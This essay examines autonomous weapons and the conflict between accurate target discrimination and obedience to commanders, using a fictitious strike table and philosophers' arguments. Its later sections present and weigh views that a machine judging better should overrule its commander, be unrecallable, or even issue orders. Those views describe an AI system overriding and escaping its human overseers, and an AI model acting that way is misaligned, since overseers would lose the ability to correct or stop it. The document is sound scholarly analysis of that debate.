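# Autonomous weapons that judge better than their commanders, and whether humans can still control them

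## Autonomous weapons and the two demands made of them

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks individual targets without further human action. Its commander is the person who decides to use it, sets its task and switches it on, whether or not that person then watches it work.

Governments, lawyers and ethicists commonly ask two things of autonomous weapons. A weapon should distinguish permissible attacks from impermissible ones accurately and without bias, perhaps better than soldiers do. It should also do only what its commander wants and expects. Most people would agree to both demands without much thought, and the US Defense Department included versions of both in a 2020 list of principles. But the demands can conflict when a machine might judge targets better than its commander. Judging here means only sorting attacks into those that the law and ethics of war allow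 and those that they forbid.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the American military's Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, rather than by their technical sophistication. Even a landmine comes close to qualifying as an autonomous weapon, because the soldier who lays it knows where it is but not who will step on it, or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) suggested in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) that this could be seen as a primitive way of delegating the decision to kill.

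Guns that defend ships are among the older autonomous weapons. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that dates from the 1970s, fires at missiles and aircraft in the last seconds of their approach. No sailor could aim and approve each burst in that time, so the crew sets the criteria for targets beforehand and switches the gun to automatic. It then fires on anything that meets those criteria.

A more recent and more aggressive kind is the loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles an area until it finds a target and dives at it. The best-known model is the Turkish Kargu 2. A United Nations panel of experts reported in 2021 that a Kargu 2 had attacked people in Libya the year before. That may have been the first attack on human beings by an autonomous weapon, but it is unclear whether the drone was selecting its own targets. Such doubts are common. The Turkish news channel Anews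 pointed out in November 2026 that public information does not always show how much humans were involved in a particular attack.

The ship's gun works for seconds, close to one ship, against targets that few civilian objects resemble. A loitering drone may search a town for an hour. The ICRC treats time and area as major factors because the longer and wider the search, the more the scene can change after the commander activates the weapon and before it strikes.

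A remotely piloted drone may look the same from the ground as an autonomous weapon, but its pilot chooses which vehicle to hit, where and when. The commander of an autonomous weapon instead supplies a description of the target, such as armoured vehicles of a certain type, and limits the attack to a set area and time. Software compares sensor readings with that description, known as a signature, and a match triggers the attack. The commander therefore cannot know in advance exactly which vehicle the weapon will hit, or where or when. A cruise missile also flies a long way unattended, but it is not autonomous in this sense because somebody chose its target before launch.

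Software that only recommends targets also falls outside the definition. Such a program may sift surveillance images and put a building at the top of a list, but a person must still order the strike. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition and as what separates autonomous weapons from these decision-support tools. The chair of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons drew a similar line in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. People have chosen the target if the planners have identified a particular enemy formation, but not if they name only a class of targets and the system finds the members.

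The distinction is less clear in practice. The ICRC warned that the human decision loses some of its meaning when officers accept a program's recommendations without checking them against other information.

Military writers describe these arrangements in terms of a decision loop. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the particular strike. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon attacks by itself while that person watches and can stop it. A human is "off the loop", or "out of the loop", if nobody can intervene when the weapon attacks. A weapon with a human on the loop is still autonomous, because it needs no further human action to attack. One example is a Phalanx on automatic with an officer at the console ready to halt it.

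### What the law of war asks of an attacker

Whoever plans an attack in an armed conflict, with whatever weapon, has to satisfy three rules of international humanitarian law, the law of war.

- **Distinction** concerns whom and what one may attack. A gunner may fire on an enemy tank but must spare the bus behind it.
- **Proportionality** limits the civilian harm that an attacker may cause in hitting a lawful target. A commander may not bring down an inhabited block of flats to kill one sniper on its roof.
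- **Precautions** are the care that an attacker must take to spare civilians, so far as is feasible. If an officer can destroy a depot just as well at night, when the market next to it is empty, he should not do it at noon.

Much of distinction looks like recognising objects in images or radar returns, which engineers know how to make a computer do. This works fairly well for tanks and warships but badly for people, because a person's legal status depends on conduct as well as appearance. Nobody may attack a fighter who is surrendering or too badly wounded to go on, even if that fighter is wearing the same uniform and lying beside the same rifle as a minute ago. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so. For such reasons the ICRC thought it highly doubtful in 2018 that anyone could program a weapon to identify enemy combatants. It added that even vehicles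 and buildings are not always simple to identify as targets, since they can pass from civilian to military use and back.

Part of judging proportionality resembles measurement. Someone has to estimate how far the blast will reach and how many civilians are within it, and a computer with good data may well do this better than a tired staff officer. Someone must then weigh the harm to those civilians against the military advantage of the strike, such as by deciding how many bystanders may die for the destruction of a bridge. Sensor readings don't contain the answer, and civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Careful officers with the same facts can disagree.

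Precautions involve both kinds of task. Checking a second time that the market is empty is a recognition task. Deciding how much delay, or how much danger to one's own troops, that check is worth requires weighing values.

So a machine that "discriminates better than a soldier" when spotting tanks may not be better at judging proportionality. The law also sets only a minimum. A soldier can decide not to shoot a lawful target, and the ICRC counted this among the differences between a person and a weapon that attacks whenever it detects a matching signature.

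### The discrimination demand

The discrimination demand is that an autonomous weapon tell permissible from impermissible attacks accurately and without bias. "Discrimination" here has its older meaning of telling things apart, and bias is one way of doing that badly. If developers train a recognition program mostly on pictures from one region, it may mistake farmers for fighters more often in another region where people dress differently and carry different tools, putting the farmers there at greater risk.

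A prominent official source for this demand is the set of AI ethical principles that the US Defense Department adopted in February 2020. They grew out of the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, an advisory panel's recommendations of 2019, which dealt with AI for both combat and non-combat purposes. AI at the department was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Department of Defense's *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the wording of all five, and three of them bear directly on weapons that choose targets:

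- **Equitable:** the department will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".
- **Reliable:** each AI capability will have explicit, well-defined uses, and the department will test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- **Governable:** engineers will design AI capabilities to fulfil their intended functions, to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to allow disengagement or deactivation if a deployed system shows unintended behaviour.

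"Equitable" comes closest to the discrimination demand, though its wording is broad enough to apply to software other than weapons. The board's version, as reported by the technology news site OODA Loop, was more specific and called for avoiding bias that would inadvertently cause harm to persons. The adopted sentence doesn't mention harm. Accuracy is covered only under "reliable", as part of effectiveness. None of the three principles sets a minimum accuracy for weapons or makes the human soldier the standard of comparison.

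The principles have also lost some of their force. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, reaffirmed them in 2021 and added six tenets for implementing them, including oversight and a risk-management approach to buying and building AI. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth set out a new AI strategy for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. He wrote that its members must accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ..." (Department of War, 2026). His passage on "responsible AI" was about ridding models of ideological tuning and of suppliers' limits on lawful military use, and he ordered officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo. He neither mentioned nor withdrew the 2020 principles. In July 2026 the *Responsible AI* web page of the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence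 Office still advised staff to ask how their systems align with the department's ethical principles.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that the department had not finished carrying out its responsible-AI policy. Of 64 planned efforts, 29 remained incomplete in April, and the division in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The auditors also questioned ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools. Four said the requirements for their projects were not aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their systems after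 deployment, which matters for governability because someone has to notice that a system is misbehaving before they can switch it off. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the reporter that the tenets were a memo and not a department instruction, but that the department had signalled that people should implement them.

The word "unbiased" now has a second official meaning. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* describes procurement guidance from October 2026 in which "unbiased AI" means language models that put factual accuracy first and stay ideologically neutral. A supplier could fully meet that standard without anyone checking whether a targeting program mistakes one population's civilians for fighters more often than another's.

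### The predictability demand

The predictability demand is that the weapon do only what its commander wants and expects. The closest American principle is "governable", and its key word is "unintended". Under this principle, unintended consequences are to be avoided, and unintended behaviour is grounds for switching the system off.

In 2018 the ICRC, which has a mandate to uphold the law of war, argued that a commander's expectations matter because humans are morally and legally responsible for decisions to use force and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. On its view, a commander can uphold this responsibility only if there is a direct link between what he or she intended and what the attack does. With a rifle or a remotely piloted drone, the choice of a specific target provides that link. The commander of an autonomous weapon has given up that choice, so the link depends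 on knowing what the weapon is likely to strike, and with what effects, given the target signature, the area and the hour.

That knowledge is called predictability. Reliability, as the ICRC uses the term, is knowledge of how consistently the weapon will work as intended, without failures. Both connect human intent with the eventual consequences of an attack.

A weapon's design can weaken the link between human intent and outcome, and so can its surroundings, since a populated area is less predictable than the deep sea. Machine learning can also weaken it, because a program derives the rules for recognising a target from examples instead of having developers write them. Developers can often observe the program's inputs and outputs without being able to trace the steps between. Testing helps to a limited extent, but if the program keeps learning afterwards, the test results no longer describe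 the weapon in the field. The ICRC held that this would effectively sever the link between human intent and outcome.

The ICRC acknowledged that no weapon is wholly predictable, even under direct human control, and it left open how much predictability is enough. It also thought that predictability alone was insufficient. A weapon might attack combatants very predictably and still trouble those who believe that a person should make each decision to kill. In a working paper for the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target humans directly and limiting the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, which are military however they are being used.

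The predictability demand ties the weapon to what the commander expects, and commanders make mistakes. Neither the American principles nor the ICRC's argument resolves this problem. A weapon that destroys the building its commander had in mind has behaved predictably even if the commander misread the map and the building is a clinic. If the weapon's software had classed the building correctly and held fire, that would have been unintended behaviour and, under the principle of governability, a reason to deactivate the weapon. A commander who can deactivate it is in charge in one sense, but he would hardly want it to carry out his mistake. This leaves open what being in charge should mean for a commander whose weapon may judge better than he does what it is about to hit.

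## Where the two demands conflict

When a machine and a commander judge the same proposed strike, they may agree or disagree, and either way the machine may be right or wrong about whether the strike is permissible. In one of these four cases, they disagree and the machine is right, as when the commander misreads the map and the software recognises the clinic.

- **They agree and the machine is right.** Both identify an enemy tank, say. The weapon attacks it, as the commander wanted, and meets both demands.
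- **They agree and the machine is wrong.** Both take a school bus for a troop carrier. The attack is wrongful whether the weapon obeys or decides for itself, so it makes no difference which of them has the final say.
- **They disagree and the machine is wrong.** The software classes an ambulance as a military lorry, but the commander can see what it is. A weapon that does as he wants will also spare the ambulance, so obedience meets both demands.
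- **They disagree and the machine is right.** This is the case of the clinic. If the weapon obeys, it destroys the clinic. If it holds fire, it defies its commander.

Only the last case forces a choice between the two demands, but the two kinds of disagreement can look the same during an attack. A commander who knew that the machine was right would usually change his order. A machine that has mistaken an ambulance for a lorry may report the same confidence as one that has correctly recognised a lorry. Engineers therefore have to decide how a weapon will behave in disagreements generally, because they cannot simply program it to disobey only when it is right. Some of those disagreements will turn out badly.

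A machine that always obeys can carry out an order better than a soldier would, but it cannot improve the order. If a commander orders it to destroy an ammunition lorry in a crowded street, it may identify the lorry more reliably than a soldier and do less damage to the houses on either side. But if the lorry is actually carrying flour, the machine will still destroy it.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, gave this point a mathematical form. They defined a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows a person's order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra value, on average, of what the robot does over what the person ordered:

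Δ = E[R(s, a) − R(s, o)]

Here s is the situation, o is the order, a is the robot's action, R measures how good an action is in that situation, and E is the average. Whenever the robot obeys, a and o are the same, so the difference is zero. The advantage can therefore be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys. A robot that always obeys can't choose better than the person giving the orders, however much it knows.

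Researchers also use this idea to test robots outside the military. *When Robots Say No* (2025), which presents a benchmark for robots that can decline commands, includes a robot that executes every command, as a lower bound and a measure of the harm of blind obedience. In one scene from the accompanying survey, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot may drop the load however carefully it lifts.

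### An invented example with 1,000 strikes

The numbers in this example are fictitious. Planners propose 1,000 strikes, of which 900 are permissible and 100 are not. The commander wants to make every permissible strike and no others, but he makes mistakes. He would order 20 of the impermissible strikes and decline 45 of the permissible ones. The machine would make 10 of the impermissible strikes and also decline 45 of the permissible ones. Their mistakes overlap on 4 of the impermissible strikes and 5 of the permissible ones.

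| Who would strike | Permissible strikes | Impermissible strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 815 | 4 |
| Only the commander | 40 | 16 |
| Only the machine | 40 | 6 |
| Neither | 5 | 74 |
| Total | 900 | 100 |

If the machine obeys, there are 20 wrongful strikes and no departures from orders. If the machine decides, wrongful strikes fall to 10, but it departs from orders in 102 cases (16 + 6 + 40 + 40), or about one in ten. It misses 45 permissible targets either way.

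The machine makes 10 wrongful strikes to the commander's 20. It avoids 16 of his but adds 6 of its own, so some people would be attacked who would have been safe had the machine obeyed. A machine that could only refuse orders would avoid the 16 without adding the 6, but it would miss some targets. The example counts strikes rather than deaths. If the machine's mistakes fell on crowded places and the commander's on empty ones, the machine could make fewer wrongful strikes and still kill more civilians.

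In the 102 disagreements, the machine is right 56 times and wrong 46 times, a much narrower lead than the halving of wrongful strikes suggests. These counts do not establish how accurate a machine must be before a commander should defer to it.

A better machine would disagree with the commander less often, but only up to a point. A machine that made no mistakes and decided for itself would cause no wrongful strikes, but it would still depart from the commander's orders 65 times, once for each of his mistakes. If it obeyed him instead, there would still be 20 wrongful strikes. Milli and colleagues proved a general version of this for a simplified series of independent decisions. As a robot's estimate of what a person values approaches the truth, the share of orders it obeys approaches the share that were the best available, which for this commander is 93.5%. They also showed that the best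 possible robot always obeys only if the person always gives the best order.

The number of departures also depends on how far the mistakes overlap. If every mistake of the machine were also a mistake of the commander, a machine that made the final decision would still make 10 wrongful strikes but would depart from his orders only 10 times. If they had no mistakes in common, it would depart from them 120 times. Tests that report only each one's accuracy would give the same results either way. To find out how often a weapon would depart from its officers' orders, a military would have to give both the same cases and compare their answers one by one.

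### What the commander has to be able to predict

In the example, the commander has an opinion about each of the 1,000 strikes. The commander of a real autonomous weapon usually does not, because he has not picked the individual targets, so "what the commander wants and expects" needs a more exact definition.

Diplomats will also have to decide how much predictability to require of autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument on these weapons, with its legal force still undecided. The ICRC urged them to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, but it is unclear what such a prohibition would cover. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that how much predictability is enough is likely to be subjective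 and to vary with military objectives.

A commander might need to know which target a weapon will hit (case predictability), which rule it will follow in choosing targets (rule predictability), or which aim its attacks will serve (purpose predictability).

The conflict is sharpest for **case predictability**. All 102 departures in the example count as failures, including the 56 in which the machine is right. Practice with the weapon would not remove them, because when the machine is right, it has often detected something the commander did not know about. If he had foreseen that it would find a clinic at those coordinates, he would not have ordered the strike.

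Strictly speaking, no autonomous weapon offers case predictability, so anyone who insists on it has to reject these weapons or require a person to approve each target. Few governments say this so directly. Much of the debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition but refers to enough human involvement to keep an attack a human decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, observe that people on all sides of the debate want all weapons to remain under human control. They credit Article 36, a British campaign group, with making control over individual attacks central to the debate. Control of that kind is fairly close to case predictability. Turkey took a much looser view in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, it told the Geneva expert group that the group's references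 to control should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

A commander can know exactly what rule a weapon follows and still not know what it will hit. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which attack radar stations and jammers. Such a missile generally locks on to the strongest radio source within its field of search and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it where both are present, it may well destroy the civilian one. Wood calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the people who used the missile in the wrong place.

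Suppose engineers programmed the missile to recognise civilian transmitters and hold fire. It would discriminate better, but it would break the rule its commander was relying on. The obvious remedy is to add the exception to the rule and tell the commander. The conflict would then remain only for exceptions nobody had anticipated.

This remedy becomes less useful as the rule comes closer to what the law requires. An officer with a map of transmitters can work out which source is the strongest, but to find "the strongest source whose destruction would not cause excessive civilian harm" he would have to make the whole judgement himself. He could recite this rule, but he could not use it to predict much.

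The Geneva negotiators have focused mostly on rules and limits. In their draft of December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), they asked states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks so that the people responsible could anticipate and control the effects. The weapon was not to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. The draft also required compliance with distinction, proportionality and precautions, and measures to reduce unintended bias. It therefore included versions of both demands but did not provide for conflicts between them. If a weapon waited past the end of its allotted hour to let a school bus go by, for example, the delay could be both a sensible precaution and a forbidden change to the mission.

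In September 2026 the chair proposed replacing the draft's requirement of understanding with a requirement that the matter "can be understood". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that he did so because actual understanding is hard to ensure. His later summary of the report that the group adopted likewise calls for the use and anticipated effects of the weapons to be understandable in different circumstances. But a weapon that an engineer can understand may still surprise the officer who launches it. Wood compares this to a dog whose behaviour is obvious to its owner but not to a stranger. In his view, predictability always depends on who is predicting.

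Training can help a commander know what to expect from a weapon, but that is only half of the demand. After working with it for months, he may learn that it never fires near ambulances, and its refusals will stop surprising him. It will still refuse when he wants a strike near one.

**Purpose predictability** requires only that the commander know the weapon will pursue his aim. *Meaningful human command* (2023) makes the related claim that the law requires a weapon to fulfil its commander's intent, so that there is a legal link between the commander and the state that deploys the weapon.

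If the commander's aim is to make every permissible strike and no others, most of the conflict disappears. In the invented example, a machine that decides for itself would fail to achieve that aim 55 times, with 10 wrongful strikes and 45 missed targets, while the commander's own orders would fail 65 times. He would get more of what he wants by letting the machine overrule him, so both demands are reasons to let it decide.

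The robot that Milli and colleagues describe is in much the same position. In their model, the person and the robot share a goal, and the person knows the goal but does not always give the order that best serves it. The robot infers the goal from the person's orders and may then disobey a particular order for the person's benefit. This argument depends on the shared goal, so it gives a commander no reason to accept a machine that pursues a different one.

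The conflict returns if the commander and the machine reach different conclusions about what the purpose or the law requires. Both may estimate that a strike on a bridge would kill about ten civilians, but the commander thinks destroying the bridge justifies those deaths, while the machine classes them as excessive. Telling the machine to serve the commander's purpose doesn't help, because a lawful strike is already the goal for both. Someone still has to decide whether the weapon will follow the commander's reading of proportionality or its own.

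A commander may also want an unlawful strike, and a weapon that shares his purpose will help him carry it out. Conroy argued that some of the most shocking harms to civilians that AI had enabled in current conflicts were meticulously planned by people using limited AI that "did exactly as asked". She doubted that focusing on predictability would do much to prevent such harms.

### Better perception and better moral judgement

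A machine can be right where its commander is wrong either because it has the facts right or because it weighs them better. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021), an earlier work that Conroy published as Devitt, describes a child who walks into a targeted building after the launch. The weapon might detect the child and abort. A commander could welcome this without giving up any authority over what counts as an acceptable strike, because the weapon would only be acting on something that happened too late for him to take into account.

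Devitt then imagines a weapon that can compare the harm of hitting different corners of the building faster than a person could. If hitting any of them would destroy the target, the choice is mostly a matter of measurement. But hitting the safest corner might leave half the target standing, and the weapon would then have to decide how much military advantage to give up for how many lives. Devitt thinks robust reasoning would seem to justify letting the weapon choose, but asks whether the weapon would still be under meaningful human control.

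Devitt uses a case from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled Scharre's sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers understood what she was doing and did not shoot her. An autonomous weapon might have attacked, perhaps legally. If the ethics of war forbade shooting her, the soldiers were right and the weapon's strike would have been wrong. Someone who thinks she was a permissible target would say the soldiers passed up a legitimate strike. People have to settle that moral question, which sharper sensors would not have answered, before they can judge either the soldiers' decision or the weapon's.

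A commander can consistently trust what a machine detects and distrust its moral judgement. When it reports a child in the building, he can look at the image or send another drone. When it judges that destroying a bridge is not worth ten deaths, no further image will show that it is right. But the commander's own moral judgement may be poor, and resisting the machine's judgement does not prove that his is better.

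There are four main answers to the conflict. One is that the better judge should decide, even if it is a machine. Another is that a human must decide, even when the machine is more accurate. A third is that humans should set the purposes and limits of an attack and leave the individual strikes to the weapon. The fourth is that a weapon may refuse an attack its commander ordered but may never start one without the commander's order.

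## The view that the better judge should decide

Some lawyers and philosophers think that if a machine would make 10 wrongful strikes where its commander would make 20, the machine should decide. People who might be hit have a much stronger interest in being spared than in who makes the decision. In *Fire and Forget*, the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh (2021) asks readers to choose between a bad human who would kill someone undeserving and a good robot that would kill only someone who deserved it, and he expects them to pick the robot. He thinks an attack needs "meaningful moral control", which for him means that the right thing happens, regardless of who or what brings it about.

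The main defenders of this view argue about what should follow if a machine judges better than soldiers do. Most of them expect that one day a machine will, but none claims that machines already judge better than soldiers in general.

### Waiting before firing

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robot can hold fire where a soldier would not. Suppose a car approaches a checkpoint at night and does not slow down. The soldier on duty has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a suicide bomber or has just missed the sign. If he waits and the driver is a bomber, he will probably die, so fear pushes him to shoot early. Anger also pushes him to shoot if a bomb killed his friend last week. A robot has no fear, anger or instinct for self-preservation, so its designers can make it wait until the car is close enough to see inside. If nobody else is near, the worst outcome of waiting is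 that the army loses a robot.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post by the philosopher Erich Riesen on the Blog of the APA, draws on Arkin. Because losing a robot is not in itself a moral loss, he thinks militaries could hold robots to stricter standards than soldiers, requiring them to do less harm to bystanders and be more certain about who is a combatant. He also mentions John Canning's hope for a "dream machine" that would target weapons instead of people. A civilian who keeps a rifle for protection would then lose the rifle, whereas a frightened soldier might have killed him.

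The robot will wait like this only if someone programs it to. A military that owns a few expensive robots may prefer them to shoot first. Arkin's argument also supports removing the soldier from the checkpoint more clearly than it supports letting software decide. A remotely piloted robot can wait for the car too, because its pilot is safe somewhere else, although the pilot may still be angry. Riesen accepts that the argument from restraint applies equally to remote-controlled vehicles, so he adds another argument about their pilots.

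Riesen starts from Bradley Strawser's principle that a state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal risk. Strawser used it to defend drones but thought objections to autonomous weapons outweighed it. Riesen extends the principle to psychological risk, such as post-traumatic stress, and to moral risk, the risk of becoming culpable for a wrongful death. A drone pilot in Nevada still faces both of these risks, despite being physically safe from the fighting.

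To show that moral risk matters in itself, Riesen imagines a possible drone strike on a house containing three terrorist leaders and three civilians. Either one commander decides, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and officers takes a blind vote. Even if both are equally likely to decide correctly, Riesen prefers the panel because it spreads the blame. He thinks the badness of blame, like that of pain, grows faster than its amount. If the badness were the square of the amount, for example, one person with 11 units of blame would suffer 121 units of harm, while eleven people with one unit each would suffer 11 in total. He expects autonomous weapons to spread blame in a similar way, from young soldiers to the companies, governments and international bodies that build, buy and regulate the weapons.

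Unlike the case for a better judge, this argument requires the weapon only to match the average human-controlled weapon in following the law of war, because the benefit goes to the soldiers. Riesen recognises that diluted responsibility might make drone pilots more careless, but says it cannot affect how a machine behaves. It could still affect how carefully people design, test and launch the machine. Riesen concludes only that governments should not ban these weapons now, and leaves open whether they should eventually use them.

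### Heller's comparison with real soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, gives a much more detailed legal argument in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He thinks critics compare autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and reliably does what he has decided to do. Heller argues that decades of psychological research show that nobody is like this, least of all in combat.

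Heller discusses a scene that Human Rights Watch used to argue against autonomous weapons. A frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch argued that a human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but an autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed individuals. Heller replies that if the guns look like toys, the task is to recognise an object. If they look real but the mother is shouting at the children to stop playing, the task is to understand a sentence, and software may be able to process her language when the soldier does not speak it. Heller concedes that without either clue, a human would be better able to tell that the children are playing.

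He then imagines a different soldier, a new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. The fighting is loud and hot, and the boys are fifteen. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or simply pull the trigger. He is able to understand what is happening, but that will not save the boys unless he uses that ability.

Heller then argues that distinction requires less understanding than critics suppose, because the law mostly goes by what people visibly do. A soldier in enemy uniform who has privately decided to give up remains a lawful target until he shows it, for instance by raising his hands or waving a white flag. The attacker must then respect the sign even if he suspects a trick. A civilian who carries ammunition to soldiers on the front line loses protection whatever his motive. Heller sees these as largely recognition tasks, and he expects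 machines to keep improving at them.

This is a good answer to the claim that a weapon must read minds, but recognising surrender can be harder than he suggests. The ICRC commentary he relies on introduces raised hands with the words "in general", so its gestures look more like examples than a complete list. The treaty also protects anyone the attacker should recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight. A man with a broken arm who drops his rifle and kneels has probably surrendered, but a program that has learned to look for raised hands may miss the surrender.

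Heller is less confident about proportionality. He accepts that machines will find it hard to estimate military advantage, and particularly hard to judge when civilian harm is excessive, but he doubts that soldiers do this well either. A cruise missile, for example, may fly for 15 minutes after launch, long enough for people to walk into the target area. He also expects accurate weapons to cause so little incidental harm that they will less often have to weigh it against military advantage. Accuracy helps only if the weapon has picked the right target, since a precise strike on a clinic still kills patients.

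Heller concludes that human control will lead to more deaths once machines comply with the law better than soldiers do. The person overseeing the weapon would have to make decisions during combat, with much the same weaknesses as any other soldier, and might also trust the machine too much or too little. When it comes to complying with the law, Heller writes, "humans are the problem, not the solution". If an autonomous weapon could spare more civilians than soldiers could, he thinks the law would even require a state to use it, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians.

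### Weapons that nobody can recall

MacIntosh makes a similar argument about when people should decide. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell holds that a human should make the decision just before a weapon kills, because that is the last chance to reconsider. MacIntosh compares this with the final phone call to the governor before an execution. Reconsidering seems to do no harm and might prevent a mistake.

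MacIntosh replies that human control can make the outcome worse. A commander may have had better information and a clearer head while planning the attack than he has in the confusion just before impact. He may know in advance that he will be tempted to call off a strike he has good reason to make. A recall signal also needs a radio link, which an enemy could use to take over the weapon. And a weapon that has to wait for approval is slower, so it may stop fewer of the people it should stop and spare fewer of those it should spare.

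MacIntosh considers an objection from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum that people learn from acting. Someone who has decided that justice requires a killing may find, when about to do it, that justice requires mercy. MacIntosh answers that not every attack teaches anything new, and that a commander can learn afterwards by studying film of the attack or talking to the victims' relatives. Learning afterwards may improve the commander's next decision, but it can't prevent wrongful killings in the attack that has already happened.

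MacIntosh thinks some second thoughts are justified. If the commander discovers that an attack will kill many more people than he predicted, he should reconsider and perhaps abort it. But if nobody can recall the weapon, only the weapon itself could call off the attack. MacIntosh would accept that arrangement, since he cares more about whether the final decision is right than about who makes it.

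Heller's argument assumes, though, that whoever launches the weapon is rational, has morally acceptable aims and has weighed the best information available. This person looks rather like the idealised soldier Heller accuses the critics of inventing. He answers that people think better before a battle than during one.

### Human certification

For that reason Heller wants to replace meaningful human control with human certification, an idea he takes from Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) by Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. She proposes that a senior decision-maker certify that the target is legitimate, and under what conditions. People would also certify the weapon, but only after rigorous testing shows that it can identify and engage such a target better than humans would in similar circumstances, including when something unexpected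 happens.

Cummings would require both the manufacturer and the military branch that buys the weapon to certify its performance and its safeguards against hacking under international standards, which did not exist when she wrote. She would also end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. Humans would stay in charge without approving individual strikes. They would choose the targets, the conditions and the weapon, and decide after each use whether it had worked well enough to use again.

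Cummings discusses two American mistakes that help in judging this proposal. In 1994 fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. The pilots had little time and incomplete information, and she thinks autonomous weapons might eventually do better in such situations. In 1999 an American guided bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the planners had faulty maps and a review failed to catch the error. Teams of analysts usually spend days or weeks planning missions against buildings, so this mistake happened in the kind of setting where Heller expects people to think well. Cummings admits that certifying a target will not prevent every such error, but says it is at least clear who is accountable.

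Her standard for weapons is strict. She cites the Tomahawk cruise missile as one that meets it, and says it hits fixed, well-mapped targets much more accurately than a pilot can. But a Tomahawk does not select its own target. Weapons that used machine learning to recognise targets did not meet her standard in 2019. A program that could identify a school bus in its normal position might fail if the bus was lying on its side, and engineers did not know how to predict such mistakes.

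Proving that a weapon judges better than a human would also take many test cases. In the invented example, the commander would have made 16 of the 100 impermissible strikes that the machine would not, and the machine 6 that the commander would not. If the two were equally good judges, chance would still divide those 22 mistakes at least that unevenly about 5% of the time. A hundred impermissible cases would therefore barely be enough to certify a machine that made half as many wrongful strikes as the commander, and testers might need another hundred for each new kind of terrain or enemy.

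A commander learns from certification how often the weapon is wrong under conditions like those of the tests. The predictability demand requires a different kind of knowledge. He does not get case predictability, and he gets rule predictability only if the engineers can state the weapon's rule. His knowledge is closer to what the ICRC calls reliability, with some assurance that the weapon will serve a lawful purpose.

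When a weapon departs from an order and is right, that would count as a success in a test of whether it judges better than a human, but as a failure under a requirement that it be predictable. Unless testers also reported how often the weapon and its officers disagreed, certification based on such a test would largely replace the requirement of predictability with a guarantee of average accuracy.

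Heller would not call this a loss of control, because he thinks an autonomous weapon only carries out its operators' intentions, even when it chooses among targets. He compares it with the Mark 46 torpedo, which seeks out any submarine within range after a helicopter launches it. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that the weapons that worry critics most will identify targets from much broader descriptions than "submarine". A broader description leaves more of the decision to the weapon, so the commander's intention determines less about any particular strike.

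### From selecting targets to giving orders

If accuracy should determine who selects targets, it should arguably also determine who gives orders. Suppose a program were better than officers at choosing which depot to attack first, when, and with which units, and following its plans would kill fewer civilians. By the same reasoning, the officers should pass on its orders or step aside, and soldiers would then be carrying out the program's decisions.

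MacIntosh accepts at least part of this view. He points out that commanders already leave decisions about life and death to subordinates, and often cannot say in advance who will die. He then imagines a commander who lets a machine decide whether anyone has to die. He also suggests that perhaps an extremely sophisticated AI should control a deterrent weapon too terrible to use lawfully, because humans might misuse the weapon or be too slow to judge whether an attack was real.

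Someone who wants machines to select targets but not to command could appeal to Riesen, who says that machines inherit their goals from people, so people would still decide what a war was for. But most command decisions, such as which depot to attack first, don't set the goal of a war, so this argument does not rule out machines making them.

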